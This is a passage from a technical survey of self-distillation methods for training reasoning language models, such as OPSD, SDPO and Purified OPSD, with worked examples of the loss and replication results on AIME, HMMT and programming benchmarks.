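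Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that is very weak by current standards. It scored 3.1% on the school word problems of GSM8K when it wrote out its reasoning after seeing a few examples. STaR raised this to 10.1% without rationalization and 10.7% with it, while fine-tuning the model to give answers without any reasoning reached 5.8%. Rationalization added only about 37 of the 7,473 training problems to the fine-tuning data, and the 0.6-point difference on the test could easily be due to chance. Rationalization helped much more with adding whole numbers, where the written working follows a fixed pattern. With it, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

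Keeping every chain that reaches a right answer also keeps some bad reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues tried to solve more problems by sampling at a higher temperature, but the resulting models were worse because more chains reached the right answer by faulty steps. In the addition task, the written steps eventually became meaningless.

### On-policy self-distillation, step by step

On-policy self-distillation, or OPSD, uses a full reference solution without asking the model to write a new one. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) introduced the method. CANON is a later variant that needs no answer key. For each problem, OPSD works as follows.

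1. The student sees only the problem and writes up to 1,024 tokens of a solution.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the problem and the reference solution, with a request to solve the problem in its own way.
3. The software places the student's text after the teacher's prompt, as if the teacher had written it. At each position, the teacher computes its probabilities for the next token, but it generates nothing.
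4. Training changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities at each position closer to the teacher's.

If p_n is the student's distribution over the next token at position n, q_n the teacher's and L the length of the student's text, the loss is

loss = (1/L) Σ_n D(q_n ‖ p_n)

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. The simplest choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

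KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_i q_i log(q_i / p_i)

This divergence is the average, over tokens drawn from the teacher, of the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The order matters, because KL(p ‖ q) averages over tokens drawn from the student instead. In their first experiments, Zhao and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical measure that CANON also uses.

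In the earlier divisor problem, the student has worked out that the divisor cannot be a multiple of 2 or 5 and has written "what remains is a". Suppose the vocabulary has only three words: "power", "product" and "number". "Power" leads to "power of 3" and the wrong answer, 82, while "product" leads to a product of 3s and 7s and the right answer, 103. After "number", the chain could still reach either answer.

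| Next word | Student | Teacher | Term in KL(q ‖ p) | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| power | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.22 | 0.42 |
| product | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.59 | 0.47 |
| number | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 |

The terms add up to a divergence of 0.37 (0.40 in the other direction). Training reduces the divergence by changing each word's score in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, which is −0.4 for "power", +0.4 for "product" and 0 for "number". The last column shows that adding exactly these amounts to the scores lowers the divergence to 0.12 and makes "product" the most probable word. Real training steps are far smaller, and they change weights that many tokens share.

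The student gets this correction whether or not its chain would have ended in the right answer. A chain usually can't reach an answer in 1,024 tokens, so OPSD never checks one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early tokens matter most because they contain the main branching points, which fits Liao and colleagues' finding that early errors do the most damage. Thinking Machines similarly found, with a stronger teacher, that the largest penalties in a wrong solution fell on the words that began a misleading line of thought. The wrong answer itself drew no penalty, because it followed predictably from what came before.

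### Why large differences need a cap

The teacher and student also differ in wording. Suppose the student would write "so" with probability 0.9 and "therefore" with probability 0.1, while the teacher's probabilities are reversed. The divergence is 1.76, nearly five times as large as in the example with "power" and "product", although the choice makes no difference to the mathematics. Without a correction, training would mostly teach the student to copy the teacher's wording.

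Zhao and colleagues measured the imbalance on ten problems, using one list of stylistic words, such as "wait", "maybe" and "so", and another of mathematical words, such as "factor" and "equation". With the prompts they used for training, the divergence averaged 0.79 to 0.92 on stylistic words and 0.06 to 0.14 on mathematical ones, depending on the model. They therefore cap how much each vocabulary entry can add at each position. They report that this made training more stable and prevented collapses in accuracy.

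A cap limits terms by their size, regardless of their meaning. The notes to the OPSD code give a default limit of 0.05, which would cut the term for "therefore" from 1.98 to 0.05. It would also cut the term for "product", the correction the student needs, from 0.59 to 0.05. Armandpour and colleagues argue more generally that a teacher's probabilities alone are not enough to tell which disagreements matter. In their tests of small Qwen3 models, the teacher's guidance was more useful on chains that ended in a wrong answer than on chains that were already right.

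Thinking mode also affects the balance. During training, Zhao and colleagues turn it off in the student's prompt and on in the teacher's, because this combination produced the largest divergence on mathematical words. They test the trained model with thinking mode on. OPSD therefore trains the short style of writing and relies on the improvement carrying over to long chains of reasoning.

### OPSD's results on the AIME and HMMT

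Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on up to 30,000 problems with worked solutions from OpenThoughts, a public collection. They compared OPSD with supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions and with GRPO on the same problems. In the first version of the paper, the student wrote up to 2,048 tokens and there was no cap. The table shows avg@16 in percent, with thinking mode on.

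| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | none | 50.2 | 35.2 | 25.4 |
| | fine-tuning | 48.3 | 36.3 | 23.3 |
| | GRPO | 52.1 | 38.3 | 26.7 |
| | OPSD | 51.4 | 39.5 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 74.6 | 65.8 | 40.3 |
| | fine-tuning | 75.2 | 66.3 | 44.4 |
| | GRPO | 75.6 | 67.1 | 42.7 |
| | OPSD | 76.0 | 66.9 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 75.2 | 68.3 | 43.1 |
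| | fine-tuning | 76.3 | 66.2 | 44.7 |
| | GRPO | 76.7 | 68.7 | 45.0 |
| | OPSD | 77.5 | 69.8 | 47.1 |

A single comparison between two of these scores is unreliable, because the difference has a standard error of about 1.9 points in the earlier example with 15 easy and 15 hard problems. Averaging over all three models and exams reduces this to about 0.65 points. OPSD's average is 2.1 points above fine-tuning's, which is unlikely to be chance, but only 0.8 points above GRPO's, which could be.

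In March 2026, Zhao and colleagues fixed errors in the prompt format and the training software, added the cap, shortened the student's text to 1,024 tokens and reran the experiments. They tested each model every 25 training steps, with 12 chains per problem. The table shows avg@12 before training and after 100 steps, with the best of the four tests in brackets.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
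|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.5 → 57.2 (57.2) | 36.7 → 41.1 (43.9) | 23.1 → 29.2 (29.2) |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.9 → 73.6 (76.4) | 66.4 → 66.7 (68.3) | 42.2 → 43.9 (46.1) |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8 → 77.8 (77.8) | 65.6 → 69.2 (70.8) | 43.9 → 43.3 (45.8) |

After 100 steps, the smallest model had gained an average of 5.4 points, about four standard errors. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 0.2 points on average and the 8-billion-parameter model gained 1.7, both within the noise. The figures in brackets look better partly because each is the best of four tests. Even if training had no effect, the best of four would be about 1.6 points above the model's true score on average.

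The rerun also weakens the first version's claim that OPSD helps more as models grow. Zhao and colleagues had argued that a larger model can make better use of a reference solution, but after the corrections, the smallest model gained most. Their argument may still hold for models that cannot follow the solution at all, though the results for these three sizes do not support it.

With thinking mode off in both training and testing, Qwen3-8B rose from 26.4% to 49.7% on AIME 2024 within 50 steps, then fell back to 38.3% by step 100. Its peak was far below the 75.8% that the original model scored with thinking mode on. As with the gains in *Train Ahead, Distill Back*, the model may mainly have recovered a way of reasoning that it had lost when thinking mode was turned off. Zhao and colleagues warn that even with thinking mode on, accuracy can collapse if training continues beyond 100 steps.

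### SDPO: a successful chain or an error message as the hint

OPSD needs a worked solution for every problem. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), which can work without one. The model samples a group of chains for each problem, as in GRPO. If one succeeds, the teacher receives it as the correct solution and then computes probabilities for the tokens of the failed chains. The teacher can also receive external feedback, such as the error message from a crashed program.

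SDPO can be seen as GRPO with a different advantage A for each token. When two of eight chains are right, GRPO assigns −0.58 to every token in a wrong chain. SDPO instead uses

A = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

In the three-word example, this gives −1.10 for "power", +0.85 for "product" and 0 for "number". The loss is the KL divergence in the direction that averages over the student's choices, although Hübotter and colleagues found the Jensen–Shannon version more stable.

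The teacher also changes slowly to follow the student, so that it can improve during training. On programming problems, a teacher that was always identical to the current student reached 36.1% before training diverged. A frozen teacher reached 48.8%, and two versions of a slowly changing one reached 49.3% and 50.6%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from keeping the teacher stable, as OPSD does.

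Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO mainly on science questions, software tool use and programming, not competition mathematics. For the first two, they trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct for five hours with each method, SDPO and GRPO, and sampled 16 answers per question. They report an average score of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. Chemistry accounts for about nine tenths of the difference. Olmo3 scored 80.0% on chemistry questions with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO, but in the eight comparisons outside chemistry, SDPO led by an average of only 0.4 points.

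The programming result is more convincing. On 131 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO, in three training runs with different seeds. SDPO needed a quarter as many sampled answers to match GRPO's final score. But programming provides error messages and failed tests, whereas an AIME answer is only right or wrong. When the teacher received only a successful attempt, the score after 60 training steps was 42.6%, compared with 48.3% when it also received the failed program's output. SDPO's advantage over GRPO might therefore be much smaller on a competition with short answers.

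Error messages also allow SDPO to learn from problems that the model has never solved. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on each of nine very hard programming problems, using feedback from its failed attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model. SDPO took 321 attempts to solve one problem that no other method solved. The test was slightly selective, because it included only problems that at least one method had solved.

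SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average. In one chemistry example, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 uses of "wait", and got the answer wrong, while the SDPO model got it right in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues regard the shorter reasoning as more efficient, but on harder problems some of the omitted doubts might have been useful.

### The case for self-distillation

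The main argument for these methods is that they provide a training signal at every token. In Zhao and colleagues' GRPO run, more than half of the batches within the first 100 steps gave no signal, because the chains for each problem were all right or all wrong. A model trained with OPSD could still learn from the same problems. But the lack of signal also means that the problems suited GRPO badly, and it might have done better on problems matched to the models' ability.

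To test how much the detail of the signal matters, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's token-level advantages into a single number per chain, which removes the detail but keeps the information from the feedback. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so both the detail and the extra information seem to help. Training on the student's own attempts also mattered. When they instead fine-tuned the model on correct solutions the teacher wrote, it scored 42.7% on the programming problems, about 6 points lower than with SDPO.

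OPSD's clearest advantage over GRPO is that it needs less computation for training. For each problem, GRPO sampled eight chains of up to 16,000 tokens, while OPSD sampled one text of up to 1,024 tokens, a 125th of GRPO's maximum total. The teacher also has to process the student's text, but a model processes existing text much faster than it generates new text. Training Qwen3-1.7B takes about 15 minutes on four processors, less time than testing the trained model on the three exams. The trained model still generates long chains when it solves a problem, so OPSD saves computation only during training.

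Neither method needs to run a stronger model during training, but OPSD still benefits from one indirectly. A more powerful model wrote the reasoning in the OpenThoughts solutions, so some of its knowledge reaches the student through the teacher's prompt. Fine-tuning on these solutions worked poorly. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the solutions being concise, since models trained to imitate them wrote shorter answers in the tests. SDPO relies less on outside help when its hints are the model's own successful reasoning chains, although it still needs an answer key or a program to identify them.

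Both teams expect the method to fail when the teacher cannot follow the reference solution or when misleading feedback distorts its probabilities. SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Hübotter and colleagues recommend it mainly for stronger models. *β-OPSD* (2026), which proposes an adjustable version of OPSD, describes the original as brittle and hard to make work reliably.

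## What controlled tests of self-distillation found

For OPSD or SDPO to work as intended, the teacher must be able to use the solution, the teacher must assign higher token probabilities to sound reasoning than to unsound reasoning, and the student must learn something it can still apply without the solution. In 2026 several teams tested these requirements separately, mostly on open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They found that teachers do use the solution, but most of the gains on competition problems come from another source.

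### What a teacher does with a solution

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) collected problems that Qwen3 models had failed in all 12 attempts and let the same models try again. Qwen3-8B failed every new attempt when its prompt contained only the problem. It succeeded in 58.6% of attempts when it was also given the reference solution, and in 1.4% when it was given the solution to a different problem instead. A blind audit found that a third of the successes closely reproduced the reference solution and that fewer than half were self-contained derivations.

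The reference solution also helped teachers recover from a student's mistake. Qiu and Agarwal cut 50 reasoning chains per model just after an error and had the teacher continue. Qwen3-8B reached a valid solution in 88.5% of its continuations with the reference and 63.0% without it. But when asked whether a partial chain was correct so far, teachers with the reference flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty ones. A teacher can apparently use the reference to solve the problem again without identifying where the student went wrong.

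OPSD uses the teacher's token probabilities, not a stated verdict, and these might still contain the missing information about errors. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) tested this at sentences that other models had marked as wrong. It measured how much the solution changed the teacher's probabilities just after an error, in standard deviations of the same quantity at correct sentences in the same chain. A teacher that did not register the error would score 0. On mid-level problems from DeepMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, the effect was +0.14 for Qwen3-1.7B and +0.21 for Olmo-3-32B-Think. The solution also only slightly lowered the probability of the student's erroneous words.

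The signal, averaged over a whole chain, did not reliably separate right chains from wrong ones for the same problem. Qiu and Agarwal found a similar result with a different measure. Corrections as clear as the one in the divisor example seem to be rare in real chains.

### Replacing or removing the solution

If the student learns from the privileged information, it should improve less when that information is false. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* by giving the teacher only a final answer, which was deliberately wrong in some runs. They trained the student for 50 steps and evaluated it on four 30-problem exams, three AIME and one HMMT, with eight chains per problem.

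| What the teacher saw | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo-3-7B-Think (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.0 | 63.5 |
| Correct whole-number answers | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| The same answers in another form | 41.5 | 58.4 |
| Wrong answers, by a fixed rule | 42.2 | 58.9 |
| Wrong answers, at random | 40.8 | 56.9 |
| Correct answers to a random sample of problems | 35.7 | 58.4 |

In the earlier example, sampling alone gives the difference between two such scores a standard error of about 1.4 points, and Li and colleagues usually used only one training seed. Training on wrong answers scored 2.3 points higher than training on correct ones, but a gap that small is no evidence that wrong answers are better. Training on wrong answers did raise the small Qwen model's score by about 7 points, or five standard errors, and that gain cannot have come from learning correct answers. The choice of training problems mattered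 more than whether the answers were correct. OLMo lost 5 to 7 points in every version.

But giving the teacher only the answer is a weak test of the method, because it hardly changes the teacher's probabilities. Across ten models, the average divergence between teacher and student was 0.016 with an answer and 0.108 with a full solution. Li and colleagues therefore tested five models with either the correct full solution or the solution to an unrelated problem. When the student wrote 256 tokens per problem, the correct solution raised the average score by 0.9 points and the unrelated one lowered it by 0.7. This 1.6-point gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so the correct solution's content may have helped a little. At 1,024 tokens, OPSD's usual length, the average score fell by 1.0 point with either solution.

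### Learning to think with thinking mode off

The original OPSD teacher was given the solution and also had thinking mode on, while the student had it off. Li and colleagues kept the difference in thinking mode but removed the solution. Tested with thinking on, three Qwen3 models averaged 53.5% before training, 56.2% after training with the solution and 55.4% after training without it. The 0.8-point difference between the two training methods is about one standard error. Nearly all of the gain came from the smallest model, which rose from 34.0% to 40.8% with the solution and 41.0% without.

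*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT and IBM, repeated the comparison with four training seeds. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with 12 chains per problem. For each way of testing, the figures come from the checkpoint (a saved stage of training) with the best average.

| Training | Tested with thinking on (%) | Tested with thinking off (%) |
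|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| GRPO with thinking off | 64.3 | 23.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.0 | 50.0 |
| Thinking teacher, correct solution | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| Thinking teacher, another problem's solution | 65.1 | 33.2 |
| Thinking teacher, no solution | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| Non-thinking teacher, correct solution | 64.6 | 19.5 |
| Non-thinking teacher, another problem's solution | 64.9 | 19.1 |
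| Non-thinking teacher, no solution | 64.5 | 20.4 |

The teacher in the last row had neither a solution nor thinking mode, and differed from the student only in the wording of its prompt. With thinking on, its student still scored 1.4 points above the untrained model. Sampling noise and choosing the best checkpoint could produce a rise of that size, so gains of around 2 points in the same column are weak evidence that a student learned anything from its teacher.

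The results with thinking off are much clearer. Only thinking teachers raised the score, and they raised it most when they had no solution to read. Their students' outputs show that the gain came from answering as the model does when thinking is on. The students reasoned at length, put an answer in a box and then wrote out a tidy solution. Up to 69.9% of their answers also contained a marker that closes a thinking block, although no block was open. The same change probably explains Zhao and colleagues' large gain on AIME 2024 with thinking off.

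Qiu and Agarwal confirmed the pattern with three training seeds on five more varied sets of AIME and HMMT problems. After 100 steps, students of thinking teachers without the solution were 15.2 points ahead at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 points ahead at 8 billion, again with thinking off. Their lead at 1.7 billion was 1.4 points, within the noise. After 20 steps, students of teachers with the solution had been ahead by 1 to 2 points, so the solution may help at first. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise attributes OPSD's gains to the transfer of thinking mode. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) finds that the solution plays a partial role in some settings.

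### The direction of the update

The theoretical case for self-distillation treats a model that has read the solution as an approximation to an ideal teacher. If π(y) is the student's probability of writing chain y, and R(y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ideal teacher's probability is

π*(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where a smaller constant β means a stronger correction. This teacher makes every right chain more probable by the same factor and changes nothing else. If a quarter of the student's chains for the divisor problem end in 103, the ideal teacher with β = 1 ends 48% of its chains there. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that learning from such a teacher changes the weights in the same direction as the policy gradient, the direction in which a small step raises the expected score fastest.

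They then checked whether real teachers behave this way. If J is the expected score on new problems, θ the weights, g a method's update and η a small step size, then

J(θ + ηg) − J(θ) ≈ η ⟨∇J(θ), g⟩

so a small step helps only if g and the gradient ∇J point in broadly the same direction. Cosine similarity measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. For Qwen3-8B tested with thinking off, GRPO's update had a similarity of +0.118, with an error of 0.050, and the six versions of OPSD had values between −0.172 and −0.157. All 24 OPSD versions for four sizes of Qwen3 were negative. On an OLMo model, both methods were too close to zero to tell apart.

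OPSD's updates were also far more consistent across seeds than GRPO's, so the method does provide the steady signal its developers promised, but that signal does not point towards higher reward.

However, the measure predicted final scores poorly. OPSD with a thinking teacher had a negative similarity but raised Qwen3-8B's thinking-off score by 14 to 25 points. Supervised fine-tuning also had a negative similarity, and it gained 31 points. The approximation holds only for very small changes to the original weights, and 200 training steps can change them much more. The comparison is good evidence that a teacher with the solution is not close to the ideal teacher, but it is weak evidence of how the model will score after training.

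### SDPO on new problems

SDPO's strongest published result was on programming, but Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same 131 problems, holding back only some of the test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems in half and trained on one half, with four seeds. On the unseen half, 200 steps of GRPO raised the scores of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points. SDPO lowered them by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points.

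SDPO did learn faster than GRPO on the problems it trained on, and its programs usually passed the test cases it had not seen. It was ahead at 80 steps, about where the original comparison stopped, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen3 models after about 160 steps. SDPO's programs for a given problem also became less varied.

Training on science subjects produced a similar trade-off. Qwen3-8B scored about the same in the subject it was trained on with SDPO as with GRPO, except in chemistry, where SDPO led 77.7% to 68.9%. But training with SDPO on any of the four sciences lowered the average score in the other areas by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

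Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, suggest that whether self-distillation helps depends mainly on the number and variety of training problems. The chemistry questions, for instance, fall into only six types. The team trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high scores on those problems and made the answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems.

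On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, GRPO improved the model's scores steadily as the number of training problems increased. SDPO lowered scores most when it had the fewest problems, and even with 14,000 the model still scored below its starting point. Short, confident answers may be enough for a few familiar types of question, but not for an exam made up of new types.

### Training on solutions written with the answer in view

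Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to lost expressions of doubt. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 problems that it could sometimes solve. With no solution in the prompt, it wrote an average of 13,054 tokens and used ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", 182.5 times. With a full solution in the prompt, including the reasoning, it wrote 1,873 tokens and used these words 8.8 times. The rate fell from 14.0 to 4.7 per thousand tokens, so shorter text explains only part of the drop. With only the solution's brief final write-up in the prompt, the model still wrote 12,036 tokens and used these words almost as often as with no solution.

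They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct chains of each kind.

| Training chains | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 92.2 |
| 800 unguided chains, about 12,000 tokens each | 51.0 | 40.0 | 90.9 |
| 800 solution-guided chains, about 2,000 tokens each | 20.2 | 12.7 | 65.5 |

The AIME scores are consistent with sampling 16 chains per problem, in which case the 34.6-point loss is far outside sampling noise. The unguided chains are the control that the team's earlier experiment with confident chains lacked. Fine-tuning on a model's own correct output does little harm in itself, so something about the guided chains causes the loss. But the guided chains differ from the unguided ones in length as well as in how much doubt they express. A model that learns to stop after 2,000 tokens would do badly on the AIME even if its tone had not changed.

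To isolate the effect of the ten words, Kim and colleagues penalized their use during GRPO training. Whenever the model wrote one of these words, they capped its advantage at −0.5. In a group with two correct chains out of eight, every token in a correct chain would normally get an advantage of +1.73, but a "wait" in that chain got −0.5. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, though less than under SDPO.

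This is the best evidence so far that suppressing expressed doubt can itself lower accuracy. However, penalizing any useful words in correct reasoning chains might do harm, so the evidence would be stronger with a second run that penalized ten equally common words unrelated to doubt.

SDPO with full solutions cut the same model's AIME 2024 score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Updating the teacher along with the student made things worse, because each increase in the student's confidence also made the teacher more confident.

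### Thinking models lose accuracy

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) left thinking mode on for both teacher and student. They trained each of five models on 15,000 problems, using three random seeds per model, then sampled 16 reasoning chains per problem on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. All 15 trained models scored lower than the models they started from.

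| Model | Before (%) | After, mean of three seeds (%) | Change, with 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 31.3 | −5.8 (−8.4 to −3.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.6 | −5.5 (−8.1 to −3.1) |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | −5.7 (−8.4 to −3.3) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0 | 68.1 | −3.9 (−6.4 to −1.3) |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 61.2 | 59.8 | −1.4 (−3.1 to +0.2) |

The training chains stopped at 4,096 tokens and the test chains could run to 38,912, so the models might have unlearned long reasoning. Kaur and colleagues tested this with a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, and the same training limit. This teacher raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 37.2% to 39.2% without the solution, but lowered it to 35.0% with the solution. The 4.2-point gap has a 95% interval of 1.9 to 6.5, so the solution did harm even when the limit stayed the same. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm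 than giving it the full solution.

The loss appeared only when the token limit at test time was high. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, because they finished in fewer tokens. At 32,000 tokens, they did no better than the originals or did worse.

This may be because a teacher that is given the solution has no need to reconsider, so it assigns low probability to words that begin a reconsideration. In one chain that reached the right answer, such a passage began with "but", and the teacher gave that word a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did. Averaged over the five models, chains shrank from 19,395 to 15,391 tokens, and words for checking, backtracking and hedging became slightly rarer even per thousand tokens.

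Lost doubt cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with thinking on throughout, accuracy fell by 2.8 points but the reasoning chains became 18% longer. In another test, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell while its uses of "wait" rose from 34,000 to 83,000 over the whole exam, which looks more like repetition than reflection. Li and colleagues capped large differences between teacher and student and trained on 1,024 tokens, whereas Kaur and colleagues used a different divergence and up to 4,096 tokens. Such settings may determine whether a model stops too early or runs on too long, and either can lower accuracy.

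### Where OPSD helped

In Li and colleagues' tests, plain OPSD seldom improved mathematics scores when teacher and student used the same mode. The table gives each model's change in average score on the same four exams after 100 steps.

| Model | Student writes 256 tokens (points) | Student writes 1,024 tokens (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +0.2 | −2.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +0.7 | +0.6 |
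| Qwen3-1.7B | +4.1 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.4 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +1.1 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −5.1 | −9.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −2.7 | −4.7 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | −0.3 | −11.3 |

Only two of the 20 changes are gains that exceed two standard errors, +4.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and +3.4 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, both with short training texts. With one training seed and this many comparisons, even those two results need to be replicated. The average change is about zero at 256 tokens and −2.8 points at 1,024. Stronger thinking models tended to lose the most. Models that follow instructions without long deliberation did better, and Kaur and colleagues saw a similar contrast on a number puzzle.

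The size of the difference between teacher and student does not predict the outcome, and no single way of measuring it works for every model. With 1,024 tokens, averaging the KL divergence over the student's choices instead of the teacher's raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's gain from 1.3 to 3.0 points but increased Qwen3-4B's drop from 4.4 to 30.3 points. Longer training, up to 300 steps, generally lowered accuracy further.

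OPSD's effect depended most on when in training it was applied. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on reasoning chains, which brought its score to 34.7%. OPSD then reduced the score to 2.0%. The average answer grew from 14,300 to 32,900 tokens, and the share with a properly formatted final answer fell from 89% to 3%, so the model had mostly stopped finishing its answers. GRPO applied at the same point left the score almost unchanged, at 33.7%. On the released, fully trained Qwen3-4B, OPSD lowered the score by 4.4 points.

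The best argument for OPSD is still that it takes little compute. Li and colleagues ran OPSD and GRPO for 50 steps each, on the same problems in the same order.

| Model | Before (%) | OPSD (%) | Processor-hours | GRPO (%) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.0 | 38.0 | 0.66 | 37.1 | 114 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3 | 60.1 | 1.13 | 62.8 | 172 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.1 | 60.8 | 2.18 | 63.4 | 280 |

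For the smallest model, OPSD did as well as GRPO with less than 1% of the computation. Its gain of 4.0 points is nearly three standard errors, and its 0.9-point lead over GRPO is noise. At 8 billion parameters OPSD lost 3.3 points, so saving computation was no advantage. Fifty steps is also a short run for GRPO, which Adhinarta and colleagues continued for 500.

### Purified OPSD

Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Purified OPSD*, try to subtract what the teacher merely copies from the solution. They run the frozen model three times over the student's text: with the problem and the solution (probabilities q), with the solution but no problem (s), and with the problem alone (p₀). The student then learns to match

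target(v) ∝ p₀(v) · [q(v) / s(v)]^(1/β)

for every possible next token v, usually with β = 1. The software also limits extreme values of the ratio. A preference that comes from the solution alone appears in both q and s and cancels.

Suppose the student assigns a probability of 0.9 to "so" and 0.1 to "therefore", and the teacher assigns the reverse. If the probabilities given the solution without the problem are also 0.9 for "therefore" and 0.1 for "so", the ratio of the teacher's probabilities to these is 1 for both words, and the student keeps its own wording.

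In the three-word example, the untrained model gave "power", "product" and "number" probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the teacher gave 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. If the solution alone gives 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, the target is 0.34, 0.60 and 0.06, which preserves most of the correction. But if the solution alone gives the same values as the teacher, the target loses the useful correction along with the copying.

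Shen and colleagues trained four thinking models with Purified OPSD on each of two datasets and report average gains of 1.5 to 4.2 points over the untrained models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. Each figure is the best of four checkpoints, which adds about a point by chance. The scores before training for the Qwen3 and OLMo models exactly match those published by Zhao and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues, so these baselines may come from runs with other software. The comparison with standard OPSD is fairer, because standard OPSD had the same choice of checkpoints. Purified OPSD scored higher in all eight cases, by 3.4 points on average. The number of words expressing doubt stayed near its original level.

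Qiu and Agarwal reproduced the gain with three training seeds, but it was smaller. At step 100, with no checkpoint selection, Purified OPSD scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the original Qwen3 models, while standard OPSD scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. On OLMo-3-7B-Think, Purified OPSD raised the score from 55.8% to 58.5%, and standard OPSD lowered it to 52.4%.

Both teacher and student used thinking mode in these runs, so the gain cannot come from transferring that mode. The runs are the best evidence that a thinking model can learn something from a reference solution through self-distillation, though the benefit is small. Repeating them with solutions to other problems would show how much of the gain depends on the solution's content.

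### Selecting or reversing the signal

A simpler fix is to train only on the positions where the teacher is useful. The teacher and student differ most near the start of a chain, and Li and colleagues found that training on the first 256 tokens worked better than training on the last 256 or on 256 spread evenly. Choosing positions by the student's uncertainty, or by how strongly the teacher favoured a token, did not help consistently.

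Qiu and Agarwal estimated that always choosing the better of the student's and the teacher's preferred next tokens at 135 branching points in Qwen3-4B's chains would raise the success rate by 11.3 points. They identified the better token in hindsight, though, and a model they trained to predict it did no better than chance.

Other variants use official answers to control the teacher's influence. RLSD uses the reward to determine whether a token becomes more or less probable, and the teacher only to set the size of the change. SRPO applies GRPO to correct chains and self-distillation to wrong ones. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reverses the teacher's signals to encourage exploration. If a teacher wrongly penalizes "wait", reversal would reward it, but reversing a signal that barely responds to errors does not make it informative about them. None of the replications described here tested these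 three methods, and Adhinarta and colleagues explicitly excluded methods that keep GRPO's reward.

### Giving the teacher a critique

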